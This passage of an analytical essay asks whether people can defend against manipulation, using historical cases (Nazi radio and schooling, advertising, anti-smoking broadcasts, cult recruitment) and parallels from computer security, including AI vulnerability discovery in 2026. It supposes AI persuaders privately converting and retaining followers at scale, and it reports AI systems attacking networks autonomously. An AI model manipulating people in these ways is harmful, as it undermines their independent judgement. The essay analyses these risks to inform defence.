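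The Nazis also used violence and arrests to win in 1933, but this would distort the estimate only if it changed the vote more in districts with good reception. An effect of 2.9 points is modest for a monopoly on radio, though only about a third of households had a set even in 1934. If the speeches influenced only those households, the effect there was nearly 9 points, but many people listened in groups, so the true figure is uncertain.

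The Weimar government's defence seems to have worked while it lasted. But in late 1932 the government put the regional broadcasters under its Interior Ministry, so Hitler inherited a centralised system. If a defence lets one authority decide what everyone hears, an attacker who takes over that authority can use it to manipulate the public. A protective AI that serves a whole population would carry the same risk.

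Once the Nazis had silenced their rivals, radio listeners had only their existing beliefs to protect them from propaganda. Better reception was associated with more deportations of Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and with fewer in places without one. Most deportations followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Adena and colleagues argue that the broadcasts must have changed some people's minds, and not merely shown them which acts the state would tolerate, because knowing that wouldn't have discouraged anyone from denouncing Jews.

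### Nazi schooling

Children had much less protection. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) analysed surveys of Germans from 1996 and 2006. It counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most extreme answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. People born in the 1930s were 5 to 15 years old when the Nazi regime fell. About 10% of them met this test, more than double the share among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s.

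The extra anti-Semitism among people born in the 1930s was no greater in towns that had more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute it mainly to schools and the Hitler Youth, which reached children everywhere. They couldn't test this directly, because there was no comparable group of children who had escaped both. This generation also shared a wartime childhood, which may have affected them in other ways.

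The effect was largest where anti-Semitic parties had done well before 1914. Families may explain part of this, since the earlier paper *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) found evidence that parents passed such attitudes on to their children. Presumably some parents passed on resistance too.

Nazi schools had years of daily contact with children, teachers whom the children trusted, and almost no competition. The German public did not adapt to this indoctrination. Foreign armies ended it after twelve years, and its effects were still visible half a century later.

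### Learning to recognise propaganda

Americans had more freedom to organise a defence. Their government had used posters, films and thousands of volunteer speakers to win support for the First World War, and many people later felt it had misled them. In 1937, twenty years after the United States entered the war, a group of academics and educators founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in New York. It published a list of seven propaganda devices, including name-calling, testimonials and the bandwagon appeal ("everyone is doing it"), and gave schools and discussion groups material for spotting them.

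The Institute for Propaganda Analysis suspended its work in 1942, soon after the United States entered the Second World War and the government again wanted public support. It left little evidence about whether its readers had become harder to mislead. Most of the propaganda devices it taught them to recognize are symmetric techniques, which can support true claims as well as false ones. An honest doctor can give a testimonial, for example. A reader who rejected every message containing one of these devices would therefore reject many truths. Modern inoculation trials teach similar skills but measure the results.

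### Contact from election campaigns

American voters later proved very hard to persuade during general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Real campaigns chose whom to contact and what to say, and reached people mostly by post, by phone or on the doorstep. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election changed about one vote in 800 on average, a result that could easily be due to chance. The highest estimate the data allow is about one in 175.

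Campaigns did better when they contacted voters many months before an election. This raised support by about 2 points when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had disappeared in the few studies that checked again later. Campaigns also did better on ballot measures, which carry no party labels, with an average effect of about 3 points.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election, voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have already heard any arguments they care to remember. Opponents didn't know which voters were in the experiment, so they weren't simply answering each message. This is encouraging for a defender who can get only a little of someone's attention. Christiano's AI might not need to reply to everything his acquaintance wrote if Christiano had already heard the best arguments on the other side.

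But party loyalty is a crude protection, because it also makes people ignore good reasons to change their vote, and it sometimes fails. Early in the 2016 campaign, the canvassing organisation Working America ran a single round of door-to-door experiments to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. According to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017), this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition.

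### Advertising

Far more money has been spent on television advertising, but its effects also seem small. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) examined 288 brands of packaged goods sold in American shops. The effect of advertising on sales is hard to measure because companies may advertise most where they already expect high sales. But television stations sell most of their slots long in advance and often in bulk, so the exact number of advertisements a city sees in a given week is partly due to chance. The study used this chance variation to estimate the effect.

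For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised sales by 0.014%, so doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%. Two-thirds of the estimates were too small to distinguish from zero. For more than 80% of brands, advertising in a given week cost more than it earned, holding other weeks' advertising fixed. Only a third of brands profited from their advertising overall, though these estimates are uncertain.

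Shapiro and colleagues found a mean advertising effect less than a sixth of the averages reported in earlier reviews of published studies. They suspect that journals favoured studies with large effects. Randomised trials from the 1980s, which probably escaped this bias, found an effect about twice as large as theirs. Viewers may have learned to ignore advertisements since those trials, but the methods and markets also differed, so the comparison can't establish that they did.

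Companies may have kept paying because managers believed the inflated research, or feared for their careers if someone showed that their advertising didn't work. Wei Dai's argument depends on a persuader being able to tell easily whether it is succeeding. For much of advertising's history, advertisers spent billions without knowing whether their ads worked. An AI that talks to each customer and sees what they buy would have much better evidence.

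People also learn how advertisers work. In 1994 the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people develop "persuasion knowledge", meaning beliefs about what persuaders want and which tactics they use. People gain this knowledge from their own purchases, conversations with friends, and commentary in the media. Once they recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently, so that a shop assistant's compliment, for example, is seen as a step in making a sale.

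Children take years to learn what advertising is for. When Thomas Robertson and John Rossiter interviewed American boys in the early 1970s, about half of the first-graders understood that commercials try to make people buy things, compared with nearly all of the fifth-graders. Every generation has to learn this again, though children can learn it from adults who already know.

People also have to notice a tactic at the right moment. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people busy dealing with a salesperson were less suspicious of flattery than people watching the same exchange. Christiano is busy with the conversation when his acquaintance writes to him, but his AI is more like the onlooker, which gives the defender an advantage.

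### Airtime for the other side

Cigarette advertising is an unusual case because regulators gave opponents of smoking time on the same channels. The lawyer John Banzhaf complained that the New York station WCBS-TV broadcast cigarette advertisements for five to ten minutes a day without adequately presenting the case against smoking. In 1967 the American broadcasting regulator, the FCC, ruled that stations showing such advertisements had to present that case too, but refused his request for roughly equal time. The FCC later said that stations had to devote a "significant amount of time" to telling people that smoking might shorten their lives.

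By 1970 the three main networks were broadcasting 1,560 anti-smoking messages a year. Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981), in *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking*, valued this airtime at $75 million, about a third of the value of the cigarette advertisements. The Cato Institute puts it at about $50 million a year for 1968 to 1970.

Lewit and colleagues used a national health survey that happened to interview some teenagers before the anti-smoking broadcasts began and others during them. The share who smoked was 14.6% in the first group and 12.4% in the second. Cigarettes also cost about 7.5% more when the second group was interviewed. The researchers estimated how teenagers respond to prices, and by that estimate the higher price alone would have lowered the share who smoked by about 1.3 points, more than half of the drop. They nonetheless concluded from a fuller analysis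 that the broadcasts had substantially reduced smoking.

Other evidence is mixed. National surveys found that teenage smoking rose from 11.5% in 1968 to 15.2% in 1970, while the messages were on the air, but those surveys have no figure from before the broadcasts. Three studies concluded that the broadcasts reduced total cigarette consumption. A fourth attributed the fall to a delayed reaction to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. A later review, *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption*, supports the studies that found an effect. The messages probably reduced smoking, but by how much is uncertain.

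Showing the messages on television may have mattered. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, poorer Americans responded little to the health scares of the 1950s, which appeared largely in print, and much more to the television campaign. A defence is more likely to work if it reaches people through the same medium as the attack.

Congress's ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect in 1971. It ended the stations' duty to balance those advertisements, so most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared. Two of the studies suggested that the ban may have increased smoking, while Lewit and colleagues estimated that it was about as good for teenagers as the policy it replaced. The tobacco companies had offered to stop advertising on air in 1969. They may have wanted to end the anti-smoking messages or spend less on competing with each other.

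An attacker can also imitate a defence. *Effective approaches to public engagement with global health topics* reports that "anti-smoking" campaigns by the tobacco company Philip Morris made young people more likely to smoke later.

The law moved slowly. Researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* recounts that the government sued the industry in 1999 for misleading the public. In 2006 a judge ordered the companies to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first television and newspaper advertisements until November 2017.

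### Recruitment into cults

Campaigns and advertisers usually want one vote or one purchase, while a cult wants people to devote their whole lives to it. "Cult" is a disputed word for a small, demanding religious or ideological movement. In the 1970s, recruiters for the Unification Church, founded in South Korea by Sun Myung Moon, invited young people to dinners and then to residential workshops with long lectures and constant friendly company. Some recruiters in California hid the church's name until their guests were deeply involved. Many parents believed the church was brainwashing their children.

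To test whether the Unification Church's workshops brainwashed people, the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended them in the London area in 1979. She reported in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) that about 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left within two years. That left fewer than 5% of the guests as members after two years. If the workshops had worked like brainwashing, many more should have joined and stayed.

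These figures come from people who had agreed to attend, so the rate in the general population would be far lower. But the figures count only those who joined, and some other guests may have left with changed values. Recruitment can also seriously harm the people who join, even if only 5% do.

Recruiting this way took a lot of time. If one member accompanied each guest through a two-day workshop, a thousand guests would take 2,000 days of members' time and produce fewer than 50 lasting recruits, or more than 40 days for each recruit. Longer workshops, which many recruits attended before joining, would add to that time.

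The most drastic defence was deprogramming. From the early 1970s, some families hired people to seize an adult relative, hold them away from the group for days, and argue with them until they renounced it. Supporters said the group had already taken away the person's freedom to choose. Opponents said deprogrammers were kidnapping people and using the same isolation and pressure they accused cults of. For a while, some American judges gave parents temporary custody of their adult children, but a California appeals court rejected this in a 1977 case about Unification Church members. In 1995 a jury awarded nearly $5 million to Jason Scott, a young man whose deprogramming had failed, and the verdict helped bankrupt the country's main anti-cult organisation. Families increasingly turned to counselling that the member could refuse.

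Former cult members' accounts of their experience depended partly on how they had left. When the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed people who had left on their own, about two-thirds felt wiser for the experience and fewer than one in ten felt duped or brainwashed. Other researchers found that people who had gone through deprogramming were much more likely to say the group had brainwashed them. They may have belonged to worse groups, they may have learned the truth about what had happened to them, or the deprogrammers may have persuaded them of a new story. This shows why a person's own view of how they formed a belief can't prove that nobody manipulated them.

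Courts found it easier to act against lies than against influence. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California let two former Unification Church members sue for fraud because recruiters had concealed who they were. Restricting emotional pressure took longer. Japanese lawyers organised in 1987 to help people who said the church had frightened them into buying expensive religious goods. Japan's parliament banned such pressure in requests for donations only in December 2022, after a man whose mother had given the church her fortune assassinated the former prime minister Shinzo Abe.

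### What the defences had in common

None of these publics was helpless, but all were slow to develop defences against new techniques. Each child took several years to learn advertising tactics, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis appeared two decades after the propaganda that inspired it, and the law often took longer. Cigarettes and Nazi propaganda did most of their harm before anyone had an adequate response.

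Opposing messages worked faster than education or law. The Weimar government's broadcasts held back the Nazi vote within about a year of becoming political, and the anti-smoking messages may have had an effect within two or three years. Both defences only required that people hear another side, which was possible because everyone knew what the attackers were saying. They did not require teaching people to recognise manipulation or deciding which individual messages were manipulative.

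The persuader's limited time also protected people. A canvasser spends a few minutes with each voter, and a commercial lasts thirty seconds. The Unification Church could spend days on each guest, but only on a small number of them. Nazi schools had nearly every child for years, and they are the clearest case here of persuasion that lastingly changed a whole generation.

### Whether the precedent carries over to AI

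Several of these protections don't depend on the technology the persuader uses. Listeners with no history of anti-Semitism resisted Nazi radio even though it was new and had no competition. Party loyalty protects voters from a leaflet whether a human or an AI wrote it. People who know what a persuader wants can be wary of tactics they have never seen, which may be why showing people a chatbot's secret instructions halved its effect on their opinions.

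Persuaders have often exaggerated their power. Goebbels claimed that the Nazis couldn't have taken power without radio, but radio's estimated effect on the Nazi vote in March 1933 was under 3 percentage points. AI companies and political consultants have similar reasons to exaggerate.

Defenders may also adapt faster than before. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had to print bulletins and train teachers, but if one protective AI detected a new manipulation tactic, its developer could share it with millions of other AIs the same day. And if anti-smoking messages helped reduce smoking with a third of the cigarette advertisers' airtime, a defender whose AI is as capable as the manipulator's might do better.

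But AI removes the limit on the persuader's time, which *Risks from AI persuasion* describes as a severe constraint on existing persuasion. An AI could give a million people the attention that the Unification Church gave a thousand. If it lastingly converted 5% of a million people as receptive as the guests Barker studied, it would gain 50,000 followers at little cost. Most of the church's recruits drifted away, but an AI could stay in touch with converts who began to have doubts. The essay predicts that persuasive AI will help ideologies keep their followers as well as win new ones.

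AI can also change its methods faster than the public learns. Suppose people take five years to see through a new technique. If one appears every ten years, they face an unfamiliar technique half the time. If one appears every month, they face about 60 at once. Many new techniques may be variations on old ones, so people could use some of what they had already learned, but public learning alone would still be too slow.

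Privacy is another difference, and perhaps the most serious. Everyone could hear Hitler's speeches, and Banzhaf could count the minutes of cigarette advertising on WCBS. Because these messages were public, opponents could prepare replies, parents could warn their children, and regulators could set rules. If an AI tells each person something different in a private conversation, rivals don't know what to answer and people have no shared message to discuss. The person's own AI can still read the conversation, but without the help that earlier defenders got from the rest of society.

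This history therefore gives some reason for optimism about short messages from strangers, especially on subjects where people already hear several sides. It gives much less reason for optimism about an AI that someone trusts and talks to every day. The closest historical case to such an AI is a school with no competitors, and the German public didn't defend itself against that kind of school.

### Manipulation that nobody recorded

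The historical record may also make people look more resistant to manipulation than they are, because people who have fully accepted an idea no longer think of it as propaganda. Suppose 30 of 100 manipulation campaigns succeeded, and historians recognise 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. They will find 56 failures and 6 successes, so the success rate will look like about 10% instead of 30%.

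Diamond engagement rings may be an example of persuasion that succeeded without many people recognizing it. The diamond company De Beers advertised heavily from the late 1930s to link diamonds with marriage, and many couples now treat the ring as a tradition. They may sincerely like it, and the custom might have spread anyway, so it is hard to say how much the campaign achieved or whether it was manipulation.

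Experiments have a similar limitation. Kalla and Broockman measured the effect of one more contact on voters who had already been through months of campaigning, and Shapiro and colleagues measured changes in the advertising of brands that most shoppers already knew. In both cases, the people used for comparison had been hearing similar messages for years. These studies can show that another message adds little, but not how much effect all the earlier ones had.

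Surveys can also miss propaganda's successes because some of the people it persuaded have died. Voigtländer and Voth found a smaller share of committed anti-Semites among men born in the 1920s than among women of the same age. They think the most fanatical men had volunteered for units of the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's army, in which unusually many soldiers died. The schooling may therefore have worked best on men who died before the survey.

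Other errors make persuasion look more powerful than it is, as when journals prefer to publish large advertising effects or persuaders boast about their skill. Barker avoided many of these problems by starting with everyone who attended a workshop, instead of with converts or people who had left in anger. Researchers could study AI companions in the same way, by measuring the values of a random sample of people before they first use one and again years later, and comparing them with a similar group who don't use one.

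## How the contest compares with computer security

Software defenders also have to worry about every opening, while an attacker needs only one. Yet banks and hospitals run on software full of flaws, and on most days nobody breaks in. Much of this is due to security tools that protect machines better than they would protect people.

### Tools for defending software

| Tool | What it does for software | Nearest counterpart for a person |
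|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the code | Lets defenders find flaws before anyone exploits them | Asking people why they believe something, or reading their conversations |
| Patching every copy | Closes a flaw on every machine that installs the update | None for people, though developers can update their protective AIs |
| Testing on a copy | Shows what an attack or a repair does before it reaches the real system | An AI simulation of the person |
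| Authentication | Confirms who is asking for access | Verifying a correspondent's identity |
| Limited privileges | Keeps one compromised part from controlling the rest | A second signature on large payments |
| Backups | Return a damaged system to an earlier state | A record of the person's earlier judgement |
| Cryptography | Makes attack vastly costlier than defence | None against persuasion |

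Inspecting code works because programmers know what a program is supposed to do. The developers of seL4, a small program at the core of some operating systems, proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. Their proof rules out whole classes of attack, including attacks nobody has thought of. A mind has no readable code and, more importantly, no specification. To prove that Christiano's mind was working as intended, someone would have to say which changes of opinion count as faults, and Wei Dai thinks defenders lack that distinction.

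Neither attackers nor defenders have the source code for Christiano's mind, which handicaps both. Even for software, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes an unresolved debate about whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more.

Authentication carries over fairly well from computer security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Lena's AI could similarly check whether a message in her sister's name really came from her sister. But confirming Oskar's identity would not reveal whether he was following a plan to convert her.

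Limiting what each part of a system can access protects a person's property better than their beliefs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that the Firefox browser runs each website in a separate "sandbox", so an attacker who takes over one page needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Requiring a second signature on a savings account does much the same, because a manipulator would have to persuade two people. Nobody knows how to build a similar barrier inside a person's mind to stop a change in one conviction from spreading to others.

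The comparison with computer security is weaker for backups. An administrator can wipe a compromised server and restore last week's version. An AI can show a manipulated person what she wrote months earlier, but she may decide that she was naive then. Restoring her old values without her agreement, if anyone could do it, would itself bypass her judgement.

The largest difference is in cryptography. A computer can encrypt a message with a 128-bit key in a tiny fraction of a second. An attacker who can only guess the key would have to try about 2^127 keys on average, which would take about 5 billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's.

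No known habit of mind makes a person enormously harder to mislead with only a little more care. A proof comes closest, since a reader can check it without trusting whoever wrote it, but few questions about how to live have proofs. Cryptography can still protect the channel by showing who sent a message and that nobody altered it, though flaws in the software can defeat that protection. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website.

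### Where people are better placed than software

Every copy of a browser has the same flaws, so one working attack succeeds on every machine that hasn't updated. People differ, so an approach that persuades one person may fail on another. An AI can adapt to each person, which means these differences protect people less than they used to, but it has to repeat the work and risk exposure each time. If every target has a 1% chance of noticing the manipulation and telling others, the chance that at least one of 100 targets does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

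A program with an unpatched flaw will fail the same way a second time, whereas someone who catches a manipulator in a lie will probably doubt that manipulator from then on. But this protection depends on people noticing the manipulation, and most people in Sabour and colleagues' trial gave no sign of suspecting the manipulative agents.

Friends can correct one another without any technical skill, and some recovery happens without help. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows why recovery matters. It treats security as a race to find a flaw, in which the defender can also repair the system after a break-in. An attack may not be worth attempting if the defender will probably find the flaw first or soon undo the damage.

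Suppose an attacker would find a given software flaw at an average rate of once a year and the defender at nine times a year. If both search at random, the attacker finds it first with probability 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If repairs take 14 days, the expected damage is 1.4 days of compromise per flaw. If the attack instead converts a person for ten years, the same odds give an expected damage of 365 days.

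Most of the effect of a single chat about policy disappears within months, so forgetting acts as a slow repair that nobody has to organise. A conversion that changes what Lena wants from her AI is much closer to the ten-year case, particularly if the AI then protects her new values.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides spend more. They give the example of a defender building a wall along a border. Half a wall is of little use because the attacker can go round it, so doubling spending on the wall may much more than double its value.

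They apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. In their simplest model, a program has *N* flaws, and the two sides search for them independently, each finding one flaw per unit of effort. If the attacker spends effort *A* and the defender spends *D*, neither more than *N*, the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender has missed, on average, a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of them. The attacker can therefore expect *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days. The table shows a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

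| Effort by each side | Share of the attacker's finds that the defender missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each put in little effort, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each has found half the flaws, the defender fixes them faster than the attacker finds new ones.

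In this model, the two sides are equally capable in every row, but the attacker's prospects still rise and then fall to nothing as both improve. So who has the advantage depends on how capable both sides are, as well as on how they compare. Pessimists about manipulation, by contrast, think that improving attacker and defender at the same rate would leave the attacker's advantage in place.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that searching for flaws does defenders little good because attackers rarely rediscover the ones defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplified model supports this argument at low levels of effort, when each side has found only a small share of the flaws. They also point out that AI tools may find more of the same flaws as one another than human experts do. That would help defenders, who can fix the flaws that both sides find.

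Four conditions are together enough to produce the rise and fall:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can stop attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover the whole attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence the system.
- With less investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- An attack that fails at every point fails overall, while success at one point is enough to do some damage.

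Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship defending itself against missiles meets the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and 80% of interceptors hit. On average, 2 missiles get through if the attacker fires 10, and 20 get through if it fires 100. So if the two sides add missiles and interceptors in equal numbers, more missiles reach the ship.

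### Whether the gaps in human judgement can be filled

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks that deceive people, such as phishing emails, for future research. Their conditions still help separate the parts of a person's life that a defender could cover completely from those it probably couldn't.

Lena's savings are a promising case for the defender because there are a limited number of ways to move money out of her account, and her bank could require a second signature for each. Passwords and legal documents are similar. In such cases a defender could in principle close nearly every gap, which would make the single-flaw argument much weaker.

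A person's convictions seem harder to secure than a computer. Fixing a weak point doesn't reliably stop attacks on it, since people can recognise a trick and still fall for it, as some did in the *AI Watchdog* experiment. The number of weak points may also be unlimited, because every new argument or friendship is another way to influence the person. And influences too small to matter individually could add up over months, so an attack might succeed overall without clearly succeeding at any one point.

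Even if the number of gaps were limited, Lena wouldn't want her AI to close them all. A browser flaw helps hardly anyone except attackers, so users usually lose little when it's fixed. But the gaps that Oskar exploits also let in good arguments and real friends, so closing them all would shut those out too.

New gaps also keep appearing. In the model, nobody adds flaws during the contest, but people move to new cities, lose relatives and start using unfamiliar technology. If Lena has 20 gaps, closes three a year and acquires one, she will have none left after ten years, but if she acquires four a year, she will have 30. Software has the same problem. Mozilla warns that code written with AI could become too complicated for people to understand, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect,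 and more complex ones.

If every attempt to manipulate Lena's convictions has some chance of succeeding, limiting the length and pace of strangers' messages would help her even if her AI never fixed any vulnerabilities.

### AI in software defence in 2026

Software defenders greatly increased their effort in 2026, which makes the year a partial test of the model. Mozilla used one of Anthropic's AI models to find 22 security flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 148. It then used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 more, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could eventually find them all. It argues that attackers have had an advantage until now because they can devote months of expert work to finding a single flaw that automated tools miss. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, this advantage shrinks.

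Mozilla is describing what Garfinkel and Dafoe call defensive saturation, but fixing 271 flaws doesn't reveal how many remain. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

Many software developers couldn't patch flaws as quickly as AI found them. Anthropic reported in May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which publish their code and often depend on volunteers, and developers had patched 75. It was still early in the 90 days that developers usually get to fix a flaw before it becomes public, but some volunteers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to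 write patches. Independent reviewers and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Anthropic's model rated as serious, and about 9% weren't real.

The gap had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by Anthropic, and 217 of them, about 0.6%, were marked as fixed. The true share is probably higher, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic had made only about a fifth of the findings public. Quality was also a problem, as the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Schneier found the low number of patches strange, and complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

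Google's threat researchers found that monthly disclosures of software flaws roughly doubled between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year, but the researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers moved quickly in one case, using an AI-discovered flaw within four days of its disclosure.

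A patch can help attackers by revealing the flaw it fixes. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system Google found in November. The system compared programs before and after an update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, and attacked websites that hadn't installed it. Google said it had not previously seen attackers use AI to do all of this without a human directing it.

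Official evaluations don't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. However, the test networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Most persuasion experiments also lack defenders, because participants face the AI alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It notes that attackers can use whatever works, while defenders of critical systems need reliable tools and are slowed down by the lack of standard quality checks.

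### Why faster patching does not carry over to minds

These results are more encouraging for software than for people. AI has made flaws much easier to find, and the slow steps are now those that depend on people, such as checking reports and writing patches. Companies that fix their own code can already move faster. Anthropic says its customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Developers may automate more of this work, because they can test whether a patch closes the flaw and whether the rest of the program still works.

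Nearly every step in repairing human judgement depends on people. Even after a developer updated its protective AIs to recognise a new manipulation technique, each person would still have to hear about the technique, believe the warning and remember it at the right moment. Finding techniques faster would therefore add to the backlog, as finding vulnerabilities faster has in open-source software.

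Nobody has the authority to repair people's judgement the way a company patches its software. Mozilla can change Firefox because Mozilla makes it, and most users are happy to let the browser update itself. People would have good reason to object if a company could revise their judgement in the same way, even to protect them. An attacker who took over such an update system could also change everyone's judgement at once.

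More secure software could lead to more manipulation of people. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where humans still add something, including insider threats. An attacker who can no longer break into a company's computers may try to win over an employee who already has access.

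### Simulated people as a test bed

Software developers can attack a copy of their own program as often as they like. The nearest equivalent for a person is a language model that imitates that person. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built such simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

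Predicting someone's survey answers is easier than predicting how months of conversation will change them. Simulated people were a poor guide to real ones in Wachowiak and colleagues' study, and Shen and colleagues' models predicted changes in belief with correlations of only about 0.4.

But a simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful to an attacker. Suppose the effects of the messages Oskar might send are normally distributed, and the simulation's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects. If his AI writes 100 messages and sends the one with the highest predicted effect, its true effect will be about 1 standard deviation above average. With perfect predictions, it would be about 2.5 above. The real gain may be smaller, because a search through many messages also tends to find ones that work only on the simulation.

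The same simulation would be much less help to a defender trying to judge one message, because its predictions would account for only 0.4², or 16%, of the variation in effects. But it would help a defender choose among many options as much as it would help an attacker. Lena's AI could write 100 versions of a warning and pick the one most likely to make her check Oskar's claims without unfairly putting her off him. Developers can also run thousands of simulated attacks to find where a protective AI fails, then confirm the most important results with volunteers.

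Lena's AI should be able to build a better simulation of her than Oskar can, because with her permission it could use years of her messages and decisions, while Oskar has only what she has told him. That would give the defender an advantage over an equally capable attacker, but only while the simulation stayed private. If Oskar stole it, he could rehearse every conversation with her and start again whenever one went badly. Her AI would have to protect the simulation like any other valuable file, with encryption and strict limits on access.
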